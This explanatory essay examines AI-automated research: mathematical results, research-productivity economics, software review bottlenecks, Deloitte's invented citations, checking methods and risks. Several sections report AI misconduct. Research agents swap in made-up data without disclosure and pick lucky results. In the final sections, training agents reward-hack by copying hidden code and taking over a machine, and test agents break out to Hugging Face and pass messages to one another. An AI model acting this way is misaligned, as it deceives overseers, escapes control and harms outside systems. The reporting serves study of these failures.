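The battery maker's test rig is somewhere in between. It can score a few dozen electrolytes at once, and nobody minds if most of them fail, so the company could reasonably let a system propose the recipes. But the company couldn't use the rig to decide whether to work on cold-weather performance at all, because most of its customers might care more about price.

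People chose the problems in every mathematical success described here. Bloom chose the 68 problems, OpenAI chose the 4,000, and Riemann stated his hypothesis 167 years ago. King lists picking questions that are "important rather than merely tractable" among the things human scientists still do better. Kirgis and colleagues also supplied the questions, but left the agents to decide much more about what a good answer would look like. No program could check whether the agents had gone wrong, so they could not simply keep trying until an answer passed.

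### The optimists' case and the sceptics'

Optimists point to the speed of improvement. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had only found solutions already in print, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported. The unit-distance result came seven months later. OpenAI attributed it to a general-purpose model, and outside mathematicians checked it. The Riemann Hypothesis followed six months after that. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and a panel of people with good forecasting records had put the chance that any of the unsolved ones would be solved by the end of 2026 at 10%.

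Sceptics reply that companies announce their successes and keep quiet about the rest. In August OpenAI published ten results and said that each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. In October OpenAI did say how many problems it had tried, which was an improvement, but it published the prompts for only ten results.

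Critics also complain that the announcements leave out human work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* acknowledges that OpenAI staff helped prepare the August manuscripts and put the proofs into Lean, though it credits the model with the mathematical arguments. Scientific American reported that experts thought two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. In the Navier–Stokes case, Alpöge and his collaborator Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies.

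These complaints affect who deserves credit and how much it took to produce a result, but a checked proof is still true, and the optimists have the better argument in mathematics. The sceptics' case is stronger for everything else. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems does not extend far beyond mathematics and code.

The studies from biology and machine learning cannot settle this, partly because they used older models. The Virtual Lab and The AI Scientist ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and even Opus 4.8 is no longer Anthropic's best model. Someone should repeat the test by Kirgis and colleagues with the model behind the October manuscripts, using twenty unpublished papers instead of two. Their authors' verdicts would be better evidence about research in general than another famous proof.

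## What happens to a research organisation when part of its work is automated?

Research organisations were getting less out of each researcher long before they had AI agents. A company that automates part of its analysis may therefore only regain the productivity it had lost.

Economists describe the problem with an equation for how research effort turns into progress:

Ȧ/A = c × S<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

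A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and machinery. Ȧ is the amount A rises in a year, so Ȧ/A is its growth rate. S is research effort, usually counted in researchers, and c is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.75, doubling them raises the growth rate by only 68%, perhaps because some researchers repeat each other's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate for ever.

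Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that a constant number of researchers cannot sustain a constant growth rate. They defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by research effort, and mostly assumed that λ, the exponent on research effort, is 1. They measured effort as the number of researchers that research spending could hire at a graduate's typical pay. The figure for the whole economy is rough because it includes spending on films and books.

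US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth has slowed somewhat. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or a little over 5% a year. It halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same pace. Companies have a similar problem. Of 469 US firms with data covering three decades, only about 12% were getting more sales growth from each researcher by the end.

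Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end this took 18 times as many researchers as at the start, according to Bloom and colleagues (*American Economic Review*, 2020). The factor is 8 by their most conservative count of the relevant spending.

Chips have the lowest β in the study, meaning that research productivity falls least for a given improvement in technology. Their β is only 0.2, so each doubling of transistors lowers research productivity by about 13%. For the whole economy β is 3.4, and a doubling of technology would lower research productivity by about 90%. Research on chips still got harder quickly, because chips improved so quickly. A company deciding where to use a research system should probably prefer fields like this, where extra effort still produces a lot of progress.

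Research productivity can also rise. In cancer research it rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell. For each published clinical trial, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one in 2006. Ideas may get easier to find while a field is new, so a system that opened up new fields could reverse the decline for a time.

### What would doubling research productivity mean?

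The Genesis Mission aims to double research productivity in ten years, which requires growth of about 7.2% a year. If the old trend continued, productivity without AI would fall to 59% of its present level in that time, so AI would have to make researchers about 3.4 times as productive as they would be without it.

It may be hard to tell whether automation has had an effect. Bloom and colleagues average growth over whole decades to smooth out its ups and downs, so a ten-year programme would produce a single number, which a recession or a war could also change.

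The OECD places the choice of metric at the heart of the debate over falling research productivity. Suppose plant breeders add two bushels an acre to corn yields every year. That is 2% growth when the yield is 100 bushels, but only 1% when it reaches 200. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, the breeders are now half as productive, though they still add two bushels a year. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. Percentage growth is the right measure for a country that wants incomes to keep rising by 2% a year, but a farmer might reasonably measure progress in bushels.

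It would be more practical to choose a few fields with agreed physical measures, such as the energy a battery stores per dollar, and compare the gains with everything spent to get them, including computing.

The equation also implies that a single jump in research effort raises growth only temporarily. If research systems triple effective effort and then stop improving, growth triples at first, but faster progress makes ideas harder to find sooner, and growth gradually returns to its old rate. With β at 3.4, technology ends up about 38% higher than it would have been. That would be worth trillions of dollars, but far less than a permanent tripling of growth. For a lasting increase in growth, effective effort has to keep growing faster than before, for instance because AI improves the AI that does the research.

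### The part that still takes as long

Suppose the battery maker needs 100 days to fix a fault. Reading, analysis and the design of new recipes take 60 days, and ageing the cells in a cold chamber takes 40. A research system does the first part ten times faster, so it takes six days and the whole project takes 46. The project is then about 2.2 times faster (100/46). Even if that part took no time, the project would still need 40 days, so it could be at most 2.5 times faster.

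In general, if a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With the first system in place, a better one could save the battery maker at most six more days, while ageing cells twice as fast would save 20. The company should probably spend its money on the cold chamber next. Research as a whole can go a hundred times faster, as the director of Genesis expects, only if the work that AI doesn't speed up takes no more than 1% of the original time.

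The formula assumes that automation creates no new work. If an engineer spends ten days checking the system's analysis, the project takes 56 days and the speed-up falls to 1.8. But automation can shorten the slow part indirectly. If the system chooses recipes so well that one 20-day round of ageing replaces two, and there is no extra checking, the project takes 26 days and the speed-up is 3.8.

Human trials are a worse bottleneck in drug development. In the earlier example, where searching took four of a drug's ten years, instant discovery would make the whole process at most 1.7 times faster. Software might help to find volunteers for trials sooner. But if doctors have to follow patients for two years to learn whether a drug slows a disease, no program can shorten those two years. A company could get more drugs per decade by running more trials at once, but it would need more patients and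 money, and each drug would take as long as before.

The drug industry gained many better laboratory tools between 1970 and 2015, but Bloom and colleagues estimate that its research productivity, measured in new drugs, fell by 3.5% a year, halving every 20 years.

### Twice as much code to review

Software development is a good test of the bottleneck argument because companies have automated so much of it and each step leaves a dated record.

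In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of accepted pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers went from submitting 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3.

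Because much else changed at the company over those months, he and his colleagues compared each developer's output with the same person's earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate is a 46% gain in output. Two alternative methods, which average over the whole period since each developer started using AI, put the gain at 14% and 18%, and neither figure is statistically firm. He and his colleagues think these methods understate the gain because it builds up with use. It seems safe to conclude that AI raised output, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

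The order to double productivity had little effect by itself. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using the tools, kept rising with use, and had doubled after about nine months. A manager who judged the tools after one quarter would have seen only about half of that gain.

Developers do not appear to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. However, bug fixes increased more than new features did, and He and colleagues can't tell whether the bugs were old or AI had introduced them.

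Code review was the bottleneck. The number of pull requests increased 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company mostly responded by letting people check a smaller share of the code, rather than by hiring more reviewers or letting the queue grow. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI program rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

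Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring. But that measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

Most companies should expect smaller gains than this one got. It put no limit on AI use, and spending on its main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Output rose by 44% in code repositories started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% rise could be due to chance. A laboratory that relies on thirty-year-old software would probably see a gain closer to 12%. He et al. also cite a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers were 19% slower with AI.

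### From code to products that people use

Accepted code is still an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the work beyond that stage, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The figures below are for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

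| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. A company that measured productivity by lines of code would think its programmers had become 17 times as productive, even if its customers noticed no difference.

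The study puts a number on the bottleneck, called the elasticity of substitution. It measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another, and at zero it cannot do so at all. Between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. If human effort stays fixed and code matters 60% to 40%, as analysis did in the battery project, finished output changes by a factor of

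(0.6 × X<sup>−3</sup> + 0.4)<sup>−1/3</sup>

where X is the factor by which code increases. Twice as much code gives 28% more finished output, and unlimited code gives only 36% more. Amdahl's law, which is equivalent to an elasticity of 0.5, would allow 150% more. So the bottleneck in software seems to be tighter than one would guess by adding up the hours. One possible reason is that extra code creates extra reviewing.

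Scientific publishing has a similar shortage of reviewers. Emami and colleagues report that submissions to the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR grew more than tenfold between 2014 and 2024 without a matching increase in reviewers. Conferences may be drifting towards the software company's solution. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (Salatino, Scherp and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis suggesting that AI may have generated 21% of reviews at ICLR.

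### The laboratory study that MIT disowned

Research managers would rather have evidence from a laboratory. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of a paper that had seemed to provide such evidence, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The paper, by an MIT doctoral student, had reported in late 2024 that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials when they had an AI tool. Prominent economists had praised it.

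The paper reported precise figures for a large effect in a real laboratory, at a time when many people wanted such a result. It did not name the company, so readers could not ask the company whether the experiment had taken place.

The software company that He and colleagues studied is also anonymous. Nothing suggests a problem with their work. They published their analysis code, and the company took no part in the analysis. But the data are private, so outsiders can't rerun the code on them, and a manager should look for the same result at a second company before budgeting for a gain of 1.46 times.

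### More papers on fewer topics

Automation may also change which questions researchers ask. According to Emami and colleagues, a 2026 study by Hao and colleagues in *Nature* found that research done with AI produced three times as many papers, but that the diversity of topics was 5% lower.

Both can happen at once because the best choice for each team may be bad for the field. Suppose a good cold-weather electrolyte might exist in any of three chemical families, with chances of 30%, 20% and 10%, and three teams are enough to find out whether a family contains one. A team working alone should try the first family. If nine teams ask the same model and all try the first, the field has a 30% chance of success. If three teams try each family, the chance of success is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. In the idea-production equation, this duplication lowers λ, so the same number of researchers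 produces less progress.

Even with the 5% loss, three times as many papers could mean more work on most topics, but AI may not have caused the whole increase. At the software company, early adopters were far more productive than their colleagues before they used AI. If the same is true of scientists, part of the threefold difference was there from the start. Papers are also an early stage of production, like commits, and nobody knows how much of the increase leads to findings that other people use.

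The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI tools can give scientists illusions of understanding, in which they believe they understand more than they do. One of these is an illusion of breadth, in which researchers think they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tool can handle. For example, a model trained on liquid electrolytes could rank 10,000 liquids for the battery maker and include no solids. A list that long looks exhaustive, so the engineers might not think to ask what was missing.

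### Do people lose the skill to check the work?

Salatino and colleagues argue that researchers are turning from creators into curators, who remain responsible for a result but lose intellectual ownership of it. They call their list of risks intentionally exaggerated, and it rests on argument rather than measurement. They also offer a good counterexample, which is that doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. Few patients would refuse an unexplained cure for cancer that had passed its trials.

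But understanding why something works helps people predict when it will fail. If the battery maker knows why an additive works, it can probably rule out some new cell designs without testing them. Otherwise, it has to test the additive again for every new design.

A 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Emami and colleagues, offers some evidence that dependence on AI coding assistants reduces people's understanding of the concepts involved. How people use the assistant also matters, so the loss may be partly avoidable. Someone who asks for an explanation and then writes the code might learn more than someone who pastes in the answer.

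An organisation that automates junior work can slowly run short of people able to check the results. Junior analysts at the battery maker used to learn the trade by tracing why cells failed, which a research system now does cheaply. If the company has 100 experienced analysts, loses 5% of those remaining each year and trains no replacements, it will have about 60 after ten years, with far more output to check. The company would see the savings in the first year but might not notice the shortage until much later.

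The usual reply is that tools have always moved skills from one task to another. Few scientists now do long calculations by hand, and science is no worse for it. Delegation can also be the only way to do the work. Heloise Stevance, an Oxford astrophysicist, looks for exploding stars by comparing new images of the sky with old ones. In *Computers can help us to do science, but they can’t understand it*, she estimates that comparing one night's images by eye would take her a year. The reply is also supported by a controlled experiment, cited by He and colleagues, in which developers who took over code written with AI help found it no harder to maintain.

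Stevance nevertheless thinks that delegation always has a downside. Complicated methods create what she calls intellectual debt, the specialised knowledge that colleagues will need to understand a method's limitations. She therefore starts with the simplest model and stops there if it works. She also worries about renting an AI agent as a research assistant. A calculator gives the same answer every year, but an AI vendor might raise the price or replace the model with one that gives different results, and years of work could become impossible to reproduce.

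The two sides disagree about whether people who learned with AI can still recognise when it is wrong. Testing people without the tools would do little to settle this, because both sides can accept that people get worse at tasks they no longer do.

The battery maker could find out by randomly assigning half of its new analysts to trace failures by hand for two years and the other half to do it with the research system. It would then let everyone use the system and give them 20 of its reports to check, five of them containing planted errors. Some of the reports should concern a type of cell that is new to the system, because its mistakes there would be hardest to predict. If both groups found about the same number of errors, the analysts who had learned with the system would still have gained the skills that matter. If they found clearly fewer, the company would have a reason to keep paying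 people to trace some failures by hand, even though the system does it more cheaply.

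## How does delegated research go wrong without anyone noticing?

In August 2025 a journalist told the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations that a report on its website cited books that do not exist. The consulting firm Deloitte had written the report under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report covered the Targeted Compliance Framework, the IT system that automates penalties for people on welfare. According to a document released by the Department of Finance, the job was to compare the system's code with the law and the employment department's policy. Deloitte had to deliver a statement on how the system was operating and a final report with options for improving it.

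On 1 July, three days before the final version was due, an official at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sent Deloitte a list of twelve "initial formatting issues" with the footnotes, according to emails the department later released. Nine were broken web links. The official had tested the links, but the references to the invented works had none, so this check could not expose them. The department had until the end of the next day to send any other comments.

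The department published the report on 14 August, according to Region, a Canberra news site. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) recounts that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, soon came across a book in it attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. The report cited it in six footnotes, with page numbers. It also cited a second book that Crawford had not written and an article by Carolyn Adams that does not exist.

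The false quotation was supposedly from *Amato v Commonwealth*, a 2019 case about automated welfare debts. The report cited paragraphs 25 and 26 for a passage about the evidence officials need before they claim a debt, and attributed it to Justice Davies, whose name it misspelled. The court's orders contain no such passage and have no paragraphs 25 or 26.

Deloitte was selling its expertise and the department was going to rely on the report, so both had good reason to check it. Perhaps each expected the other to catch mistakes. Deloitte (2025) later apologised and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

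Deloitte was less frank at first. On 22 August it drafted a press statement saying that a few titles "did not fully match the corresponding sources". It then replaced the invented book attributed to Crawford with a chapter from a different book, citing the same chapter in all six footnotes. A reference should identify where a claim came from, so if six claims can be given a new source afterwards, they probably did not come from either one.

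The report also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. The journalist pointed out that the report used the article to support a recommendation, although Carney was arguing against a similar approach. Deloitte called this objection misguided. A library search is enough to expose an invented book, but someone has to read a real source to find out whether it supports the claim.

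The new version appeared on 3 October, just before a long weekend. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes. The new version also disclosed, for the first time, that Deloitte had used an OpenAI language model. Deloitte maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. That may be true of the findings about the code, which did not depend on law books. But the department had paid for assurance, and its deputy secretary told Deloitte that the wrong citations had damaged confidence in the findings. Deloitte's other product, the *Statement of Assurance* (2025), also needed corrected citations, and the department's page for the report records further corrections in February 2026.

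Deloitte refunded A$97,587, about 22% of the contract, according to a press release from the Australian Greens about a Senate hearing. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that by December the government was reviewing whether Deloitte should stay on its list of approved suppliers. When an agency lets a supplier use AI, new contract templates from the Department of Finance require the supplier to use only approved systems, check their output and keep detailed records. Planned clauses, described in Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*, would keep consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI.

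### Flaws that do not appear in the finished paper

Anyone who suspects a reference can look it up, but a flaw in method is harder to find because every number in the finished paper may look right. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and Sakana AI's The AI Scientist v2, for four such flaws.

The task was invented so that the language models could not have seen the answers. The system receives rows of coloured shapes, with each row labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. For example, the rule could be to accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The system has to develop a program that predicts the labels, and then write a paper about it.

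A benchmark is a standard set of test problems, and almost any method looks good on an easy one. Luo and colleagues prepared 20 benchmarks of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names, shuffled them and asked each system to choose four. When the list included the best previous scores, which were higher for easier benchmarks, 47% of The AI Scientist v2's choices came from the easiest of five groups, compared with 18% when the scores were left out. Agent Laboratory did not choose by difficulty. In 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four benchmarks on the list, which would happen by chance about once in 4,800 runs.

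Data leakage occurs when a program learns from the examples later used to test it. To detect this, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that it had learned from the flipped labels.

Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory looked at the test labels in 20 runs each. But The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% to 100% in four runs because it had swapped the full dataset for a small part of it or for made-up data. It did not always disclose this in its papers, so a reader could have mistaken a score of 100% on made-up data for a breakthrough. Agent Laboratory made similar swaps in two runs and disclosed neither.

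Luo and colleagues gave AI research systems two equally reasonable metrics, or formulas for turning results into a score. One gave more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many colours. The researchers then flipped labels so that one metric would give a lower score, to see whether the systems would report only the higher one. They found no evidence of such selective reporting, but the systems chose metrics arbitrarily. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape metric in all 20 runs in which the instructions listed it first, even when its score was the lower of the two. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric in 16 of 40 runs and used something else, such as a measure it had devised.

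The worst results concerned choosing what to report after seeing the outcomes. Suppose a system develops 20 methods that would each be right 70% of the time in the long run, and tests each on 100 examples. If their mistakes are unrelated, luck alone will typically give the best of the 20 a score of nearly 79%. A paper that reports only that score is misleading, even though the system did obtain it.

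Luo and colleagues took groups of five finished experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best results during development had the worst test score. They then let each system choose which experiment to report or build on. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the weakest development results before the change, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

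This flaw comes more from the design of the systems than from the language models, since both systems show test scores to the component that picks the winner. Developers could hide the scores until the choice is final. Luo and colleagues studied only two systems, using old models on one kind of machine-learning task, so their percentages may not apply to newer products. But a better model in a system with the same design could still pick lucky results.

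Agents also invent results when a task is too demanding, as Emami and colleagues observed in their own test of ten research tasks. In *Sibyl-AutoResearch*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for similar errors in the files of a research system they had built. They found duplicate results, outdated numbers and statistics that the data didn't support. The system's checks had blocked these errors, toned them down or sent them back for repair.

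In one run, the draft paper earned a high score for its writing even though it had duplicate result files and lacked a necessary comparison. An automatic grader that rewards clear prose could approve a paper with flawed data. Wang and colleagues give no error rate, and they could count only the mistakes that were caught.

### Cheap hypotheses and false findings

Even a system with none of these flaws will produce false findings if it tests enough hypotheses. Suppose the battery maker tests 1,000 additives, 50 of which help in the cold. Its test detects 80% of the additives that work (the test's statistical power) and wrongly passes 5% of those that don't. The company will find 40 of the 50 good additives and pass about 48 of the 950 useless ones, so about 46% of its findings will be true.

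A research system then lets the company propose additives with almost no effort, and it tests 10,000. The engineers had already put their best ideas in the first 1,000, so the rest are less likely to work, and only 100 of the 10,000 (1%) do. The company now finds 80 good additives and passes 495 useless ones, so only 14% of its findings are true. The larger search found twice as many good additives, but the extra 9,000 tests added about 447 false findings and only 40 true ones.

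In general, if a share t of the hypotheses is true, the share of findings that are true is

(power × t) / (power × t + false-positive rate × (1 − t))

When t is small, the share falls almost in proportion to t. The company can raise the share again by using a stricter threshold or repeating the tests.

| Test of 10,000 additives, of which 100 work | True findings | False findings | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
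| One test, 5% false-positive rate | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| One test, 0.1% rate, same amount of data | 31 | 10 | 76% |
| One test, 0.1% rate, 2.2 times the data | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| 5% rate, then retest everything that passed | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| 5% rate, then retest twice | 51 | 1 | 98% |

A stricter threshold loses most of the good additives, because weak but real effects no longer pass. (The figure of 31 assumes a standard two-sided test.) Keeping all 80 with the stricter threshold takes about 2.2 times as much data on each of the 10,000 additives. Retesting the 575 additives that passed the first time adds only about 6% more tests. A company that delegates a large search should probably budget for the second round before it starts the first.

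These figures assume the false findings are due to chance. If one corner of the cold chamber is two degrees too warm, additives tested there will look good every time. A replication is therefore worth more if it uses different equipment, and preferably different people.

An expert can also raise the share of true hypotheses before any testing by discarding implausible ones. Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute in Seattle, tried its AutoDiscovery system with researchers at the hospital group Providence. Some of its hypotheses were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense, and the system became much more useful once the researchers contributed their knowledge.

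### More work for the people who check

If an engineer needs a week to look into each finding, the battery maker's first 88 would take less than two years and the 575 from the larger search would take eleven. Scientific conferences have a similar problem.

In a review cited by Emami and colleagues, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, found 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025. All 51 papers had passed peer review. In 2026, ACL, a leading conference on language technology, flagged more than 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent work.

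These papers are a small share of the thousands that such conferences accept, and a false citation does not make a theorem false. Reviewers may reasonably spend their time on the argument instead of the bibliography. Still, a citation is one of the easiest things in a paper to check, so reviewers who had no time for that probably did not check whether the code trained the model on test data.

Submissions to NeurIPS and ICLR grew tenfold in the decade to 2024, doubling roughly every three years. To keep up, conferences would need to double the number of qualified reviewers just as often, but most doctorates take longer than three years. Few AI agents could write a paper before 2024, so they cannot have caused most of that growth, but they are adding to a reviewing load that was already too heavy.

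In *The Age of AI Agents Demands a New Scientific Paradigm*, Mo (2026) calls the distance between what science produces and what people can check the verification gap. The gap was wide before agents arrived. In 2015 a large project replicated only 36% of the psychology studies it repeated. Mo calculates that the gap could grow 250-fold to 30,000-fold in five years if agents' abilities keep doubling every four to seven months and checking does not improve. That seems too pessimistic, because the doubling refers to the length of tasks agents can complete, not the number of findings they produce, and some checking can be automated.

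### Which check finds which mistake

| Check | Mistakes it finds well | Mistakes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Invalid steps in mathematics | A formal statement that differs from the question |
| Independent replication | Chance findings, invented data, lucky results | A fault that both laboratories share |
| Provenance records | Invented sources, old numbers, swapped datasets | Evidence the system never looked for |
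| Review of code and logs | Data leakage, changed metrics, unreported runs | Anything the logs leave out |
| A second AI system | Simple errors in a large volume of work | Errors that both systems make |

Provenance is a record of the data, steps and decisions behind a result. Mo argues that agents make such records necessary because the usual pressures on people do not work on them. Colleagues can question a scientist whose result looks odd, and a scientist who invents data may lose their career. An agent does not face that risk, and its account of what it did may be inaccurate. Mo therefore wants software to record each step automatically, including which data support which conclusion.

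Such a record could have exposed Deloitte's invented book, because there would have been no document to connect to the footnotes. But the record has to come from the software that opens the files and runs the code, since a language model asked afterwards to list its sources can invent those too.

Luo and colleagues measured how much logs and code help in detecting flawed studies. They gave a Google language model a set of automated studies, half of them with one of the four flaws, and asked it to identify the flawed ones. It was right 51% of the time with only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code as well. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code for any study done by an AI system.

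Even with 74% accuracy, most of the model's warnings would be wrong if few studies were flawed. With the logs and code, it caught 78% of the flawed studies but wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If a journal received 1,000 studies and 100 had a flaw, the model would flag 78 flawed studies and 270 sound ones, so fewer than one in four of its 348 warnings would be right. An editor could use the warnings to decide which studies to examine first, but not to reject any. Luo and colleagues also planted many of the flaws themselves, and natural ones may be harder to spot. A newer model might do better.

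A second AI checker may miss the same errors as the first, as Co-Scientist's judges can. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both. If both are copies of one model, close to 20% could get past. Models from different companies probably fall in between, since their makers train them on much of the same public text. For citations, searching a library catalogue is a better second check than using another language model.

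People cannot inspect everything, so Mo proposes three levels of review. Software would run basic checks on all results, people would examine the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest, and experts would fully review the claims with the highest stakes. Even the random sample can catch serious errors. Deloitte's report had about 140 footnotes, and at least eight cited the nonexistent works attributed to Crawford and Adams. An official who spent five minutes on each of 40 random footnotes, less than half a day's work, would have had a 94% chance of finding at least one of the eight.

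An essay summarised in The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research* suggests that research institutions may need specialists whose job is to validate AI-assisted work.

### What scientists want to check themselves

Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026) describes interviews with 17 scientists about what they would need before trusting an agent with their own studies. Several already check AI answers against the original publications. They worry about subtle mistakes in confident text and about tools that retrieve only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis.

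Ai2 concludes that checking the final answer is not enough. Researchers may also need to know whether the agent followed the method they asked for, which files it opened and which sources it left out. A correct result may still be unusable if the agent read confidential data without permission. The seventeen participants, from a network Ai2 had surveyed before, are not a representative sample, and Ai2 builds research agents itself. But the participants' worries match the failures that Luo and colleagues measured and those Rudge found.

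Ai2 proposes testing whether agents overlook contradictory evidence, but it has yet to develop such a test with scientists. Omissions may be the hardest failure to detect, because checking every reference in a report will not reveal a study the system left out. Someone has to search the literature separately to find it, which is the work the institution wanted to delegate, so doing this for every report would cancel much of the saving. A ministry could instead have a librarian repeat the search for one report in twenty to estimate how often the system misses something important.

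## What harm can a research system do through its actions or its inventions?

A false report does harm when someone relies on it. A research system can also do harm while doing the research, for example by breaking into another company's computers. Some correct results are dangerous in themselves, such as a working recipe for a poison.

### What the institution wants and what it scores

Suppose the battery maker wants a battery that still works after ten winters. It gives its research system the narrower goal of finding an electrolyte that lets a cell hold its charge at minus twenty degrees. The test rig measures only the voltage of each cell after one night in the cold chamber. An electrolyte that lasts one night and fails within a month would get a perfect score. Almost any electrolyte would too if the system could access the chamber's controls and raise the temperature.

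Both are reward hacking because they raise the score without giving the company a battery that lasts ten winters. The short-lived electrolyte at least meets the written goal, so the company can blame its own test, but turning up the heat makes the test worthless.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real case from training. An agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original code. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a flaw that let it reach the hidden copy, pasted the code into its answer and received a high score. In its chain of thought, the text it generated while working through the problem, the agent questioned whether this was allowed and then wrote, "We just need solve. Fine."

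That score affected later behaviour because the task was part of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Broken tasks are especially harmful in this kind of training. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a sound task, solves it honestly 300 times and cheats successfully three times. Cheating is then about 1% of what the training rewards. If the task is impossible to solve honestly, the same three successful cheats are all of what the training rewards.

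In one task that OpenAI found in its training data, an agent had to give a post on a test website a particular time, but the page had no way to set it. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time there and got its reward. This sort of probing became more common during a training run. OpenAI adds that acceptable and unacceptable shortcuts are hard to separate, since a shortcut can be exactly what a user wants. AlphaEvolve's matrix method is an example of a useful shortcut.

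### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face is an online platform where researchers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into it.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Each agent was meant to work alone and without internet access in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

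Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw in question. Agents stuck on a task discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal store of software packages. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

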